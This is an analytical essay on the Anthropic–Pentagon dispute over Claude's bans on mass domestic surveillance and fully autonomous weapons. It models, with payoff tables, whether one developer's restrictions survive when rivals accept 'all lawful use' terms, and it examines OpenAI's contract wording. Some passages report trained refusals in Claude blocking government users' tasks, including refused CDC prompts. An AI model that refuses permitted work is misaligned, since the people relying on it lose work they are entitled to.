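# Whether one AI developer's use restrictions survive when rivals accept unrestricted government terms

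## What was restricted, who was buying, and what it means for a limit to survive

A use restriction is an AI developer's rule that customers may not use its model for a stated purpose. The developer can write the rule into a contract or usage policy, or train the model to decline such requests. A government may be able to avoid the restriction by buying a similar model from a competitor that doesn't impose it. In 2025 and 2026, the United States Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fought over two use restrictions, and the Department moved its work to other companies' models. Their dispute is the main evidence on whether one developer's restrictions can last when its rivals will sell without them.

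### The buyer and the sellers

The Department of Defense runs the US armed forces. In September 2025, President Trump gave it a second name, the Department of War, which officials and court papers now mostly use. Pete Hegseth heads the department. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, represented it in negotiations with Anthropic.

In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to four American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The stated purpose was to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of answering one question. The companies' best-known products (Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok) all use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce human-like answers. So the Department had four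 suppliers of broadly similar products before the quarrel began.

But Claude had a head start. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and had used a dedicated version called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting. Claude reached classified systems largely through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor whose software the military uses widely. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Department or to a prime contractor and takes no part in running it. The restrictions therefore reached military users indirectly, through a usage policy that the platform partners had accepted.

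### The two restrictions and the standard set against them

That policy was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited what the court called "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive used slightly different words (Amodei, 2026). He named the two exceptions as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The ban does not cover partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, or lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Amodei did not say how many people must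 be surveilled before surveillance becomes "mass", so somebody has to decide the borderline cases.

The Department's standard is "any lawful use". In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put that language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The same passage called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". With Anthropic the Department used the phrase "all lawful uses", which means the same thing. Defense One (2026) explained that under this language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Department applies to force in general.

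As written, the two positions differ little. An "all lawful uses" contract already excludes illegal surveillance programs and weapons, so Anthropic's two restrictions make a difference only where the law allows mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's case

The argument about weapons is mostly about engineering. Language models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons cannot match the judgment of trained troops. He did not rule them out permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He said the Department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. On this reading,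 the restriction resembles a manufacturer's warning about its own product, and it would lose much of its basis if models became reliable enough.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance would remain even if models improved. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, and can do this for a very large number of people. Amodei argued that, to the extent that this is legal, it is because the law has not caught up with the technology. In private emails, Anthropic also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

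Anthropic also denied asking for a say in military operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. The company had worked with the Department under these restrictions from the start, and to its knowledge they had not slowed adoption. It accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

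### The Department's case

The Department's central argument is about authority. When Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on February 27, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Without the invective, this is a serious position. Congress, the courts and the president already set limits on force and surveillance, and voters can remove the politicians among them but not a supplier. If the law on purchased data is out of date, Congress can change it, and Anthropic is free to lobby for that like anyone else. The surveillance restriction seems to me the more vulnerable of the two to this argument, because it forbids something on the ground that the law is wrong to allow it.

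The other argument is that commanders who plan around a model need to know it will work during an operation. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. On January 3, 2026, an operation captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the raid, and Michael wrote that an episode of this kind made him doubt whether the software would keep running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed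 the Department in court, allowed that a company may decline the government's business. But Thayer argued that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

Two courts have disagreed about how much uncertainty there is. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. The Department's lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the Department took any action, Amodei had also confirmed to it that Anthropic did not object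 to the use an Anthropic executive had asked about.

The federal appeals court in Washington put more weight on training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing government users' tasks. A deployed model may be static, but each new version involves new training, and the Department cannot use an old version forever. Hegseth's January memorandum asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

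This is a fair reply, but it proves less about the contract than the Department needs. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause does not remove a refusal that was trained into a model. The Department largely conceded this in California, where it said it would worry about hidden changes to the model whatever its contractual rights. The clause might still help by giving the Department grounds to demand a fix. On the whole, though, the operational argument supports careful testing of every vendor's models, and it is the argument about authority that directly concerns the two restrictions.

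NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is right, the restrictions limited the Department little in practice, and giving them up would have changed little in the short run. Yet the parties could not agree on who should have final authority over how Claude is used.

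### Chronology

The four developers received their awards in July 2025. That fall the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to the Department's three million personnel, and the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft terms from December, and Hegseth's memorandum followed on January 9, 2026. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. That same day Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, which bars a company's products from specified government systems and from contractors' work on them, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4, the same day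 Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". Anthropic sued, and the California court suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. A second designation, under a different statute, stayed in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Meanwhile, the Department was moving its work off Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the last stage of the move, and by early October the Department had said it no longer used Anthropic's products. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

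### Three senses of survival

"Survive" has at least three reasonable meanings here, and whether Anthropic's limits survived may depend on which meaning we use.

A limit can survive most easily in the developer's own terms, because that depends only on the developer's willingness to lose a customer. Anthropic has kept both restrictions through the loss of its Pentagon business and more than eight months of litigation. The record is mixed even by this measure, because the company agreed during the negotiations to give up most of its other restrictions on the Department's use.

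A limit can also survive in the government's contracts, where it binds the buyer. The buyer has to agree to it, though, and a buyer with alternatives has little reason to do so. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A court can stop the government from punishing a company for its terms, but neither ruling for Anthropic required the Department to accept them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but still treated the Department as free to choose its AI vendor, and the court's earlier injunction did not require the Department to use Claude.

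Finally, a limit can prevent the use. People who care about surveillance or autonomous weapons presumably want this from a limit, but it is much harder to establish. A contract clause may not prevent anything, since Anthropic cannot directly see what the Department does with Claude. A refusal trained into the model can stop a task without any clause, but only while the customer keeps that model. And if the Department never builds a fully autonomous weapon around a language model, the reason may be its own policy, the law, or that the models do not work well enough. To credit the restriction, one would need some evidence that the Department wanted the use, that it could not use another company's model instead, and that the restriction prevented it.

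## Why one developer's refusal can fail when rivals are willing

A developer's limit on use can survive in a government's contracts only if the government agrees to it. Whether it agrees depends on what else it can buy, which depends on what rival developers are willing to sell. The examples use simple arithmetic to explain both decisions, and their numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

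### The buyer's choice

Suppose a buyer uses vendor A, which restricts some uses, and could move to vendor B, which restricts nothing. By moving, the buyer gains unrestricted terms. It loses whatever A's model does better than B's, and it pays the switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost performance involved in moving work from one model to another. So it keeps A only if:

> A's quality lead + switching cost > value of unrestricted terms

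In this example, all values are in millions of dollars over a four-year contract. At first, A's lead is worth 60 to the buyer, switching would cost 80, and the buyer values unrestricted terms at 100. The lead and the switching cost total 140, which is more than 100, so the buyer keeps A and accepts the restriction. Then B's model improves, and A's lead shrinks to 30. That alone would leave a total of 110, and A would still keep the contract. But engineers have meanwhile connected B's model to the buyer's systems, which cuts the switching cost to 50. The total is now 80, so the buyer drops A, even though neither the restriction nor the value the buyer places on unrestricted terms has changed.

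A could try to save the contract with a discount, which in this example would have to be a little over 20. But a discount can't exceed the contract's value. Anthropic's award from the Department was worth at most $200 million, so it could not have cut its price by more than that.

The buyer pays the switching cost once but benefits from either the quality lead or the unrestricted terms every year. In the opening example, the lead is worth 15 a year and the unrestricted terms 25, so staying with A costs the buyer a net 10 a year. That comes to 40 over four years, half the switching cost, and 100 over ten years, enough to justify switching. For a buyer like this, a high switching cost therefore only delays the switch. To keep the contract indefinitely, A needs a quality lead worth more than the unrestricted terms and must renew that lead with each generation of models.

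In February 2026, Claude's lead over rival models and the difficulty of replacing it were both large. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, removing it would require technicians to take out each integration piece by piece, the replacement to pass strict security reviews, and users to give up a tool they rely on.

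*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) reviewed work showing that switching costs tie customers to a vendor and give the vendor market power over them after the first sale. A vendor would normally use that power to raise its price. Pentagon officials feared that Anthropic could use it to decide which operations went ahead. Michael told a podcast that leaders were alarmed to find the department "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). The comparison with a price rise is imperfect, though, because the two restrictions were already in Anthropic's policy when the department chose to rely on Claude.

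### Two sellers deciding whether to hold

All this assumes that B is willing to accept unrestricted terms. If B imposed the same restriction as A, the buyer could not avoid it by switching to B, so B would not undermine A's limit.

The usual way of thinking about B's decision comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The three, then at OpenAI, worried that companies racing to build AI would spend too little on safety. They called this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. Use restrictions can create the same problem, although the three were writing about spending on safe development. A developer that keeps a restriction alone loses the sale, and the restriction does little unless its rivals keep it too.

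Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer equally good products to a buyer that must buy one of them. The contract yields a profit of 8. If both sellers keep a limit on how the product is used, or both drop it, they get 4 each. If only one drops the limit, that seller gets all 8. The limit takes effect only if both keep it, and each seller then gets an extra benefit because it thinks the forbidden use is dangerous or wrong. In the first case, this benefit is worth 2 to each seller. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

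| Benefit of the limit = 2 | B holds | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A gives way** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Two developers, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma if each must choose between keeping its use restrictions and accepting unrestricted government terms, with the following payoffs. If B keeps its restrictions, A gets 8 by accepting the terms and 6 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A therefore accepts whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so they get 4 each when they could have had 6 each by refusing.

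Now suppose that each seller values the limit at 6.

| Benefit of the limit = 6 | B holds | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A gives way** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Only the top left cell has changed, but A now prefers to hold if B holds. If B gives way, A still prefers to give way. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The outcome is stable when both hold or both give way. With these payoffs, the dividing line between the two games is a benefit of 4, the half of the contract that a seller could take from its rival by giving way.

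Which remedies can work depends on whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold. Under Askell and colleagues' condition, A cooperates if its expected payoff from holding exceeds its expected payoff from giving way. In the assurance game, that means 10p must be greater than 8p + 4(1 − p), which is true when p is above two thirds. Anything that makes A confident enough in B can therefore preserve the limit, such as a public commitment, a jointly drafted clause or the open letter that employees of rival developers wrote. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from holding is only 6p, and no probability satisfies the condition. Even if A were certain that B would hold, A would get 8 by giving way and 6 by holding.

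Sellers in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law against the use or a penalty for breaking an agreement. Askell and colleagues noted that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is not always true.

Two thirds is still a demanding threshold. A seller that has no idea what its rival will do might put the chance that the rival will hold at one half. It would then give way, although both sellers would most prefer that both held. Askell and colleagues allowed for this case by weakening an older definition of a collective action problem, which required that each party do better by defecting whatever the others do. Their version requires only that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do.

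Researchers disagree about which game AI developers and governments are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory test scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. One of its prisoner's dilemmas concerns two rival states negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contends that even a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the danger of losing control is so great that each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes the labs' failure to pause training after a 2023 open letter to the fact that none could be confident the others would follow. That would be an assurance problem, but their inaction is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would have kept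 training even if it were sure the others would pause.

The evidence on use restrictions is thin. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns about how the military might use their models. This suggests they placed some value on a limit but does not show that they valued it more than the business they could win without it.

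### A third seller that does not want the limit

Another seller, C, thinks the restriction is a mistake. It would rather every seller dropped the restriction than every seller kept it, an order of payoffs that game theorists call Deadlock. Reassuring C that the others will keep the restriction is pointless, because C never wanted to cooperate.

A developer like C might come to accept a limit if it expected to have to pay for misuse, for instance through lawsuits. The game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers an analogy. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both play unsafe and 1 each if both play safe, but unsafe play adds to that player's own risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping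 disaster. Safe play therefore earns more once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent.

Without some such change, C will always give way, but this does not always break the coalition. Suppose A and B both hold. As before, the buyer accepts the limit if the lead of the better of the two over C, plus the switching cost, exceeds the value of unrestricted terms. Let unrestricted terms be worth 100 again, and let the switching cost be 30. If the lead is 90, the total is 120, and the buyer accepts the limit despite C's offer. If the lead is only 40, the total is 70, and the buyer moves to C. A and B then lose both the contract and the limit, and each would do better to give way and compete for a share of the business. C can therefore break the coalition alone, even with a clearly worse product, as long as the gap is smaller than 70.

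How good C's model must be depends on the task. A model that drafts memos well may be useless for sorting intelligence. The buyer could also use A's model for everything A permits and C's only for the tasks A forbids. C's model would then only have to be better than having no model for those tasks. A's restriction would remain in its contract, but it would not stop the buyer from using AI for the forbidden tasks. Even if every company refused, the buyer could replace C's model with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

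In February 2026, xAI was in C's position. A source told Axios that xAI was the lab that had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and by February 25 it had reportedly signed an agreement. The Department still kept bargaining with Anthropic for two more days, and broke off only when it also had a framework with OpenAI. This is weak evidence that officials thought Grok alone could not replace Claude, because Hegseth had set the deadline before the OpenAI talks began and Michael wanted several suppliers anyway.

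### What the buyer can do to the game

A large buyer can change both the sellers' payoffs and what they believe about each other, starting by talking to them separately. Frenkel, Metz and Barnes's New York Times article, *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, reconstructs the last week of negotiations from interviews with a dozen people. The day after Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Michael about a deal, and within a day they had a rough framework. On the afternoon of February 27, Anthropic's executives believed they were a few words away from a compromise, but Michael already had OpenAI as an alternative.

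When talks are secret, each developer has to guess whether its rivals are still refusing. A developer in the assurance game might refuse if it could see its rivals refusing, but accept if it thought they might already have signed. Officials also encouraged pessimism. In mid-February, one told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed to the Department's terms, without saying which, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. People familiar with those two companies' talks later said the situation was much less clear. Accurate or not, remarks like this lower p for everyone who hears them.

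Separate talks also let the buyer pay one seller to give way first. In the assurance game, if B expects A to hold, B gets 10 by holding and 8 by giving way, so a bonus of slightly more than 2 is enough to move it. Once B has signed, A gets nothing by holding and 4 by giving way, so it gives way without a bonus. Economists call this divide and conquer. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which the first party receives enough to act alone and each later party receives only enough to act given that the earlier ones have. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied what changes when a rule forbids the buyer to offer different contracts to different parties, or to steer them all toward the outcome it prefers.

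Secrecy can undermine this tactic, because A concedes for little in return only if it knows that B has signed. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and a party that receives a surprising offer does not change its view of what the others were offered. However, Li (2025), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, showed that a buyer can strictly prefer private contracts when it also has to worry about an outsider it cannot contract with. A buyer might do best to bargain in private and then publicize the first signature. The Department's conduct came close to this, whether or not anyone planned it. Altman announced the OpenAI agreement on the night of February 27, and Hegseth reposted the announcement.

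The buyer can also bring in more suppliers. Michael said that he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy, and in May he promised that the Department would never again depend on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the Department wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* quoted a Department press release describing an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Most of this is ordinary prudence, since no military wants to depend on one software company. But a buyer with several models already connected can switch between them very easily, so the next vendor that wants a restriction will have to rely almost entirely on having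 a better model.

More suppliers also make it harder for sellers to hold together. Suppose A believes that each rival will hold with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them hold is 73 percent, which is above the two thirds that the assurance game required. A fourth rival brings it down to 66 percent, just below. (The threshold itself would probably rise too, because each seller's share of the contract would be smaller.)

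Finally, the buyer can punish a holdout. If holding alone brings a penalty of 6 as well as the loss of the contract, A must be 83 percent confident that B will also hold, up from 67 percent. The Department threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which it said it could use to force the company to work with the government. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with the other three labs.

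A threat of exclusion works much better against one company than against four. The Department could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers, but it could hardly have excluded every leading American developer while also ordering its officials to adopt AI quickly. Shortly before the deadline, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* appealed to OpenAI and Google on this basis, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models gives developers leverage only if they use it together.

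### Where the arithmetic is weakest

The tables leave out what a developer loses by giving way. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, because so many employees protested (Fortune, 2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over its Pentagon agreement, objecting to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization. Customers can react too, and Parameter reported that a backlash against OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

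The loss of staff and reputation from giving way can change the game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each seller values the limit at 2, if this loss lowers a seller's payoff by 3, giving way alone yields 5, less than the 6 each seller gets when both hold. The game is then an assurance game, in which each seller does better to hold if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold. If the loss is 5, a seller does better to hold whatever its rival does.

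Anthropic behaved like a seller of this last kind. It kept both restrictions for months after OpenAI had signed and the government had punished Anthropic. The hope that rivals would join it or that the Department would compromise might explain its refusal before the deadline, but not its persistence afterward. A seller that holds out regardless can still lose the contract, because the buyer needs only one good alternative. Whether the limit survived in the government's contracts therefore depended on how much the other companies would lose by giving way, which may depend on who has already done so. A company that follows two rivals probably attracts less anger than the first to sign, but engineers who object can threaten to leave more credibly while at least one competitor is holding out and hiring.

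Sellers also expect to compete for later contracts. Askell and colleagues thought one-off games make cooperation look too unlikely, because in repeated games a company can build trust early and has reason to fear retaliation. Suppose the sellers in the original prisoner's dilemma face a series of similar contracts, and each holds until the other gives way, then gives way on every later contract. Holding is worthwhile if the chance of another contract after each one is at least one half. But the first company onto a classified network may keep the customer for years. If that raises the reward for giving way first from 8 to 12, holding is worthwhile only if the chance of another contract is at least three quarters.

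It is uncertain how much unrestricted terms were worth to the Pentagon. The Pentagon said it planned neither of the restricted uses, so if the value came only from planned uses, it should have been close to zero, and the Pentagon would have had no reason to give up a model it liked. Some of the value was practical, as officials complained of gray areas around the two restrictions and called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a vendor. Much of the rest seems to have come from the principle that the government decides, which Michael pressed in the talks, according to a person familiar with them cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Precedent must have mattered too, because a concession to Anthropic would have invited three other developers to ask for the same.

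A buyer that cares this much about who decides may drop a vendor that restricts use, almost regardless of how much better that vendor's product is. Narrowing the restriction may not help, since even a narrow one leaves the vendor with a veto. But the way the negotiations ended does not fit a dispute purely about who decides. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the last disagreement was about a particular use, collecting and analyzing commercial bulk data on Americans. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. The Department either wanted to use Claude that way or wanted to keep the option.

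Personal relationships explain some of what happened. People interviewed by Frenkel and colleagues said that Michael preferred dealing with Altman and that the men involved had often not got along. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggested that the deal might revive if Anthropic accepted wording about lawful use and donated to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. If such a donation could have helped, accepting "unrestricted terms" was valuable partly for reasons unrelated to what the terms allowed.

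The tables also give each seller only two choices, to hold the limit or give way. Askell and colleagues acknowledged the same simplification in their own analysis, noting that in practice cooperation comes in degrees and companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-purposes standard but also negotiated the right to put technical guardrails on its systems. Whether that counts as holding the limit depends on which uses the contract allows those guardrails to block.

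## What the other developers agreed to

Eight companies other than Anthropic have agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks, and all eight accepted some version of the lawful-use standard. Their other terms seem to differ a good deal, but it is hard to be sure because only OpenAI among them has published any of its contract.

Inside Government Contracts (2026), a legal blog, read Hegseth's January strategy as ruling out any usage policy that constrains a model more than statute does. Hegseth said in a speech that month, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." By this standard, a contract that only repeats the law is unrestricted, even if it discusses surveillance and weapons at length. A restriction that goes beyond the law also needs someone outside the Department who can detect a forbidden use and respond to it.

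### Who signed, and when

OpenAI, Google and xAI started with unclassified systems. By mid-February 2026 their models were available on those systems under agreements in which the companies lifted their ordinary safeguards, Axios reported. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept such a deployment. The difficulty was that the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", which left OpenAI no say over which uses were acceptable. OpenAI went ahead anyway and announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. The standard mattered little for that kind of work because people would mostly use the models to make slides faster, according to one of Axios's sources.

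xAI was the first of the three to sign for classified systems. A Defense official confirmed the agreement on February 23 to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which also reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use". The company had already shown less hesitation about weapons than its rivals. It was the only leading developer to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI offered only to translate voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

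On that same Monday, one source described OpenAI as "not close to getting a deal". Altman announced one late on Friday, February 27, hours after the government moved against Anthropic, and said it reflected OpenAI's principles on surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

Google signed two months later, on April 27, 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) attributes the date to a person familiar with the matter. The deal amended Google's existing contract and included API access, which lets the Department's own software call Google's models directly. The same day Google signed, more than 560 of its employees published an open letter urging their chief executive to refuse such an arrangement, according to The Next Web's *Google signs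 classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Pentagon official confirmed that the agreement contains the "lawful use" language.

On May 1 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named all eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their technology would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold secret and more highly classified data, for "lawful operational use". The list had only seven names that morning, and Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* reported that the Department had negotiated with Amazon late into the previous evening.

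May 1 is the date of the announcement, but some of the contracts may have been signed later. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract while others were still finalizing details. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, hadn't yet released a model to the public, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*.

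In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical (Warren (2026)). She also asked whether the Department had offered any of the eight suppliers narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and whether it was negotiating with others. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic into accepting the standard.

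ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil only on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said in September that military users already had both models on Maven, the Palantir system where many had used Claude.

### OpenAI's contract language

Most of what the public knows about these terms comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it posted on February 28 and updated on March 2. OpenAI listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It therefore claimed to keep both of Anthropic's restrictions and add a third. But the contract language it quoted lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the prohibitions that follow rely heavily on existing law.

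The weapons clause bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban applies only once someone has established that such a requirement covers the weapon in question. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* pointed out that the directive does not require human approval before a strike and does not define "appropriate". Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, wrote that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons.

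If the Department decides that a weapon meets the directive even though no person approves its targets, the Department's policy doesn't require human control and the clause doesn't apply. Anthropic's restriction would have barred Claude from that weapon whatever the directive required. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited, because it covers only decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities".

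The Department could also relax its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They date Directive 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date, and the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives. Perhaps an unpublished part of the contract fixes the dates. Even so, that would not resolve Anthropic's complaint, which was about the law as it stands now.

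The terms on surveillance changed after the announcement. In the February version, the Department could not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and its handling of private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other listed authorities. It was unclear whether these limits covered purchased data, since the government might not regard it as private.

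Tech Policy Press inferred from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases. OpenAI came away from its talks with the impression that the Pentagon considered such surveillance illegal and was not planning any. Both accounts can be right if the Pentagon doesn't count analyzing purchased data as mass domestic surveillance.

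After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording on March 2 that says the system "shall not be intentionally used" to surveil Americans at home. The Department also accepted that this prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans through commercially acquired personal data. On its face this is a large concession, because Anthropic's talks had broken down over commercial bulk data on February 27, and three days later the Department apparently gave OpenAI a written promise on the same subject.

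Critics focused on the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026), "That's the get out of jail free card right there." An analyst might have the model search a huge file of phone locations for one foreign agent. The model would also process the movements of many Americans, and the Department could say it had not intended to monitor any of them. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and Warren asked in her letter whether the eight contracts allow it. The new wording also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the promise to what the law already requires.

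The amendment's status is also in some doubt. On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not yet formally signed it. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's signed agreement reflects its three red lines, but the statement did not mention purchased data.

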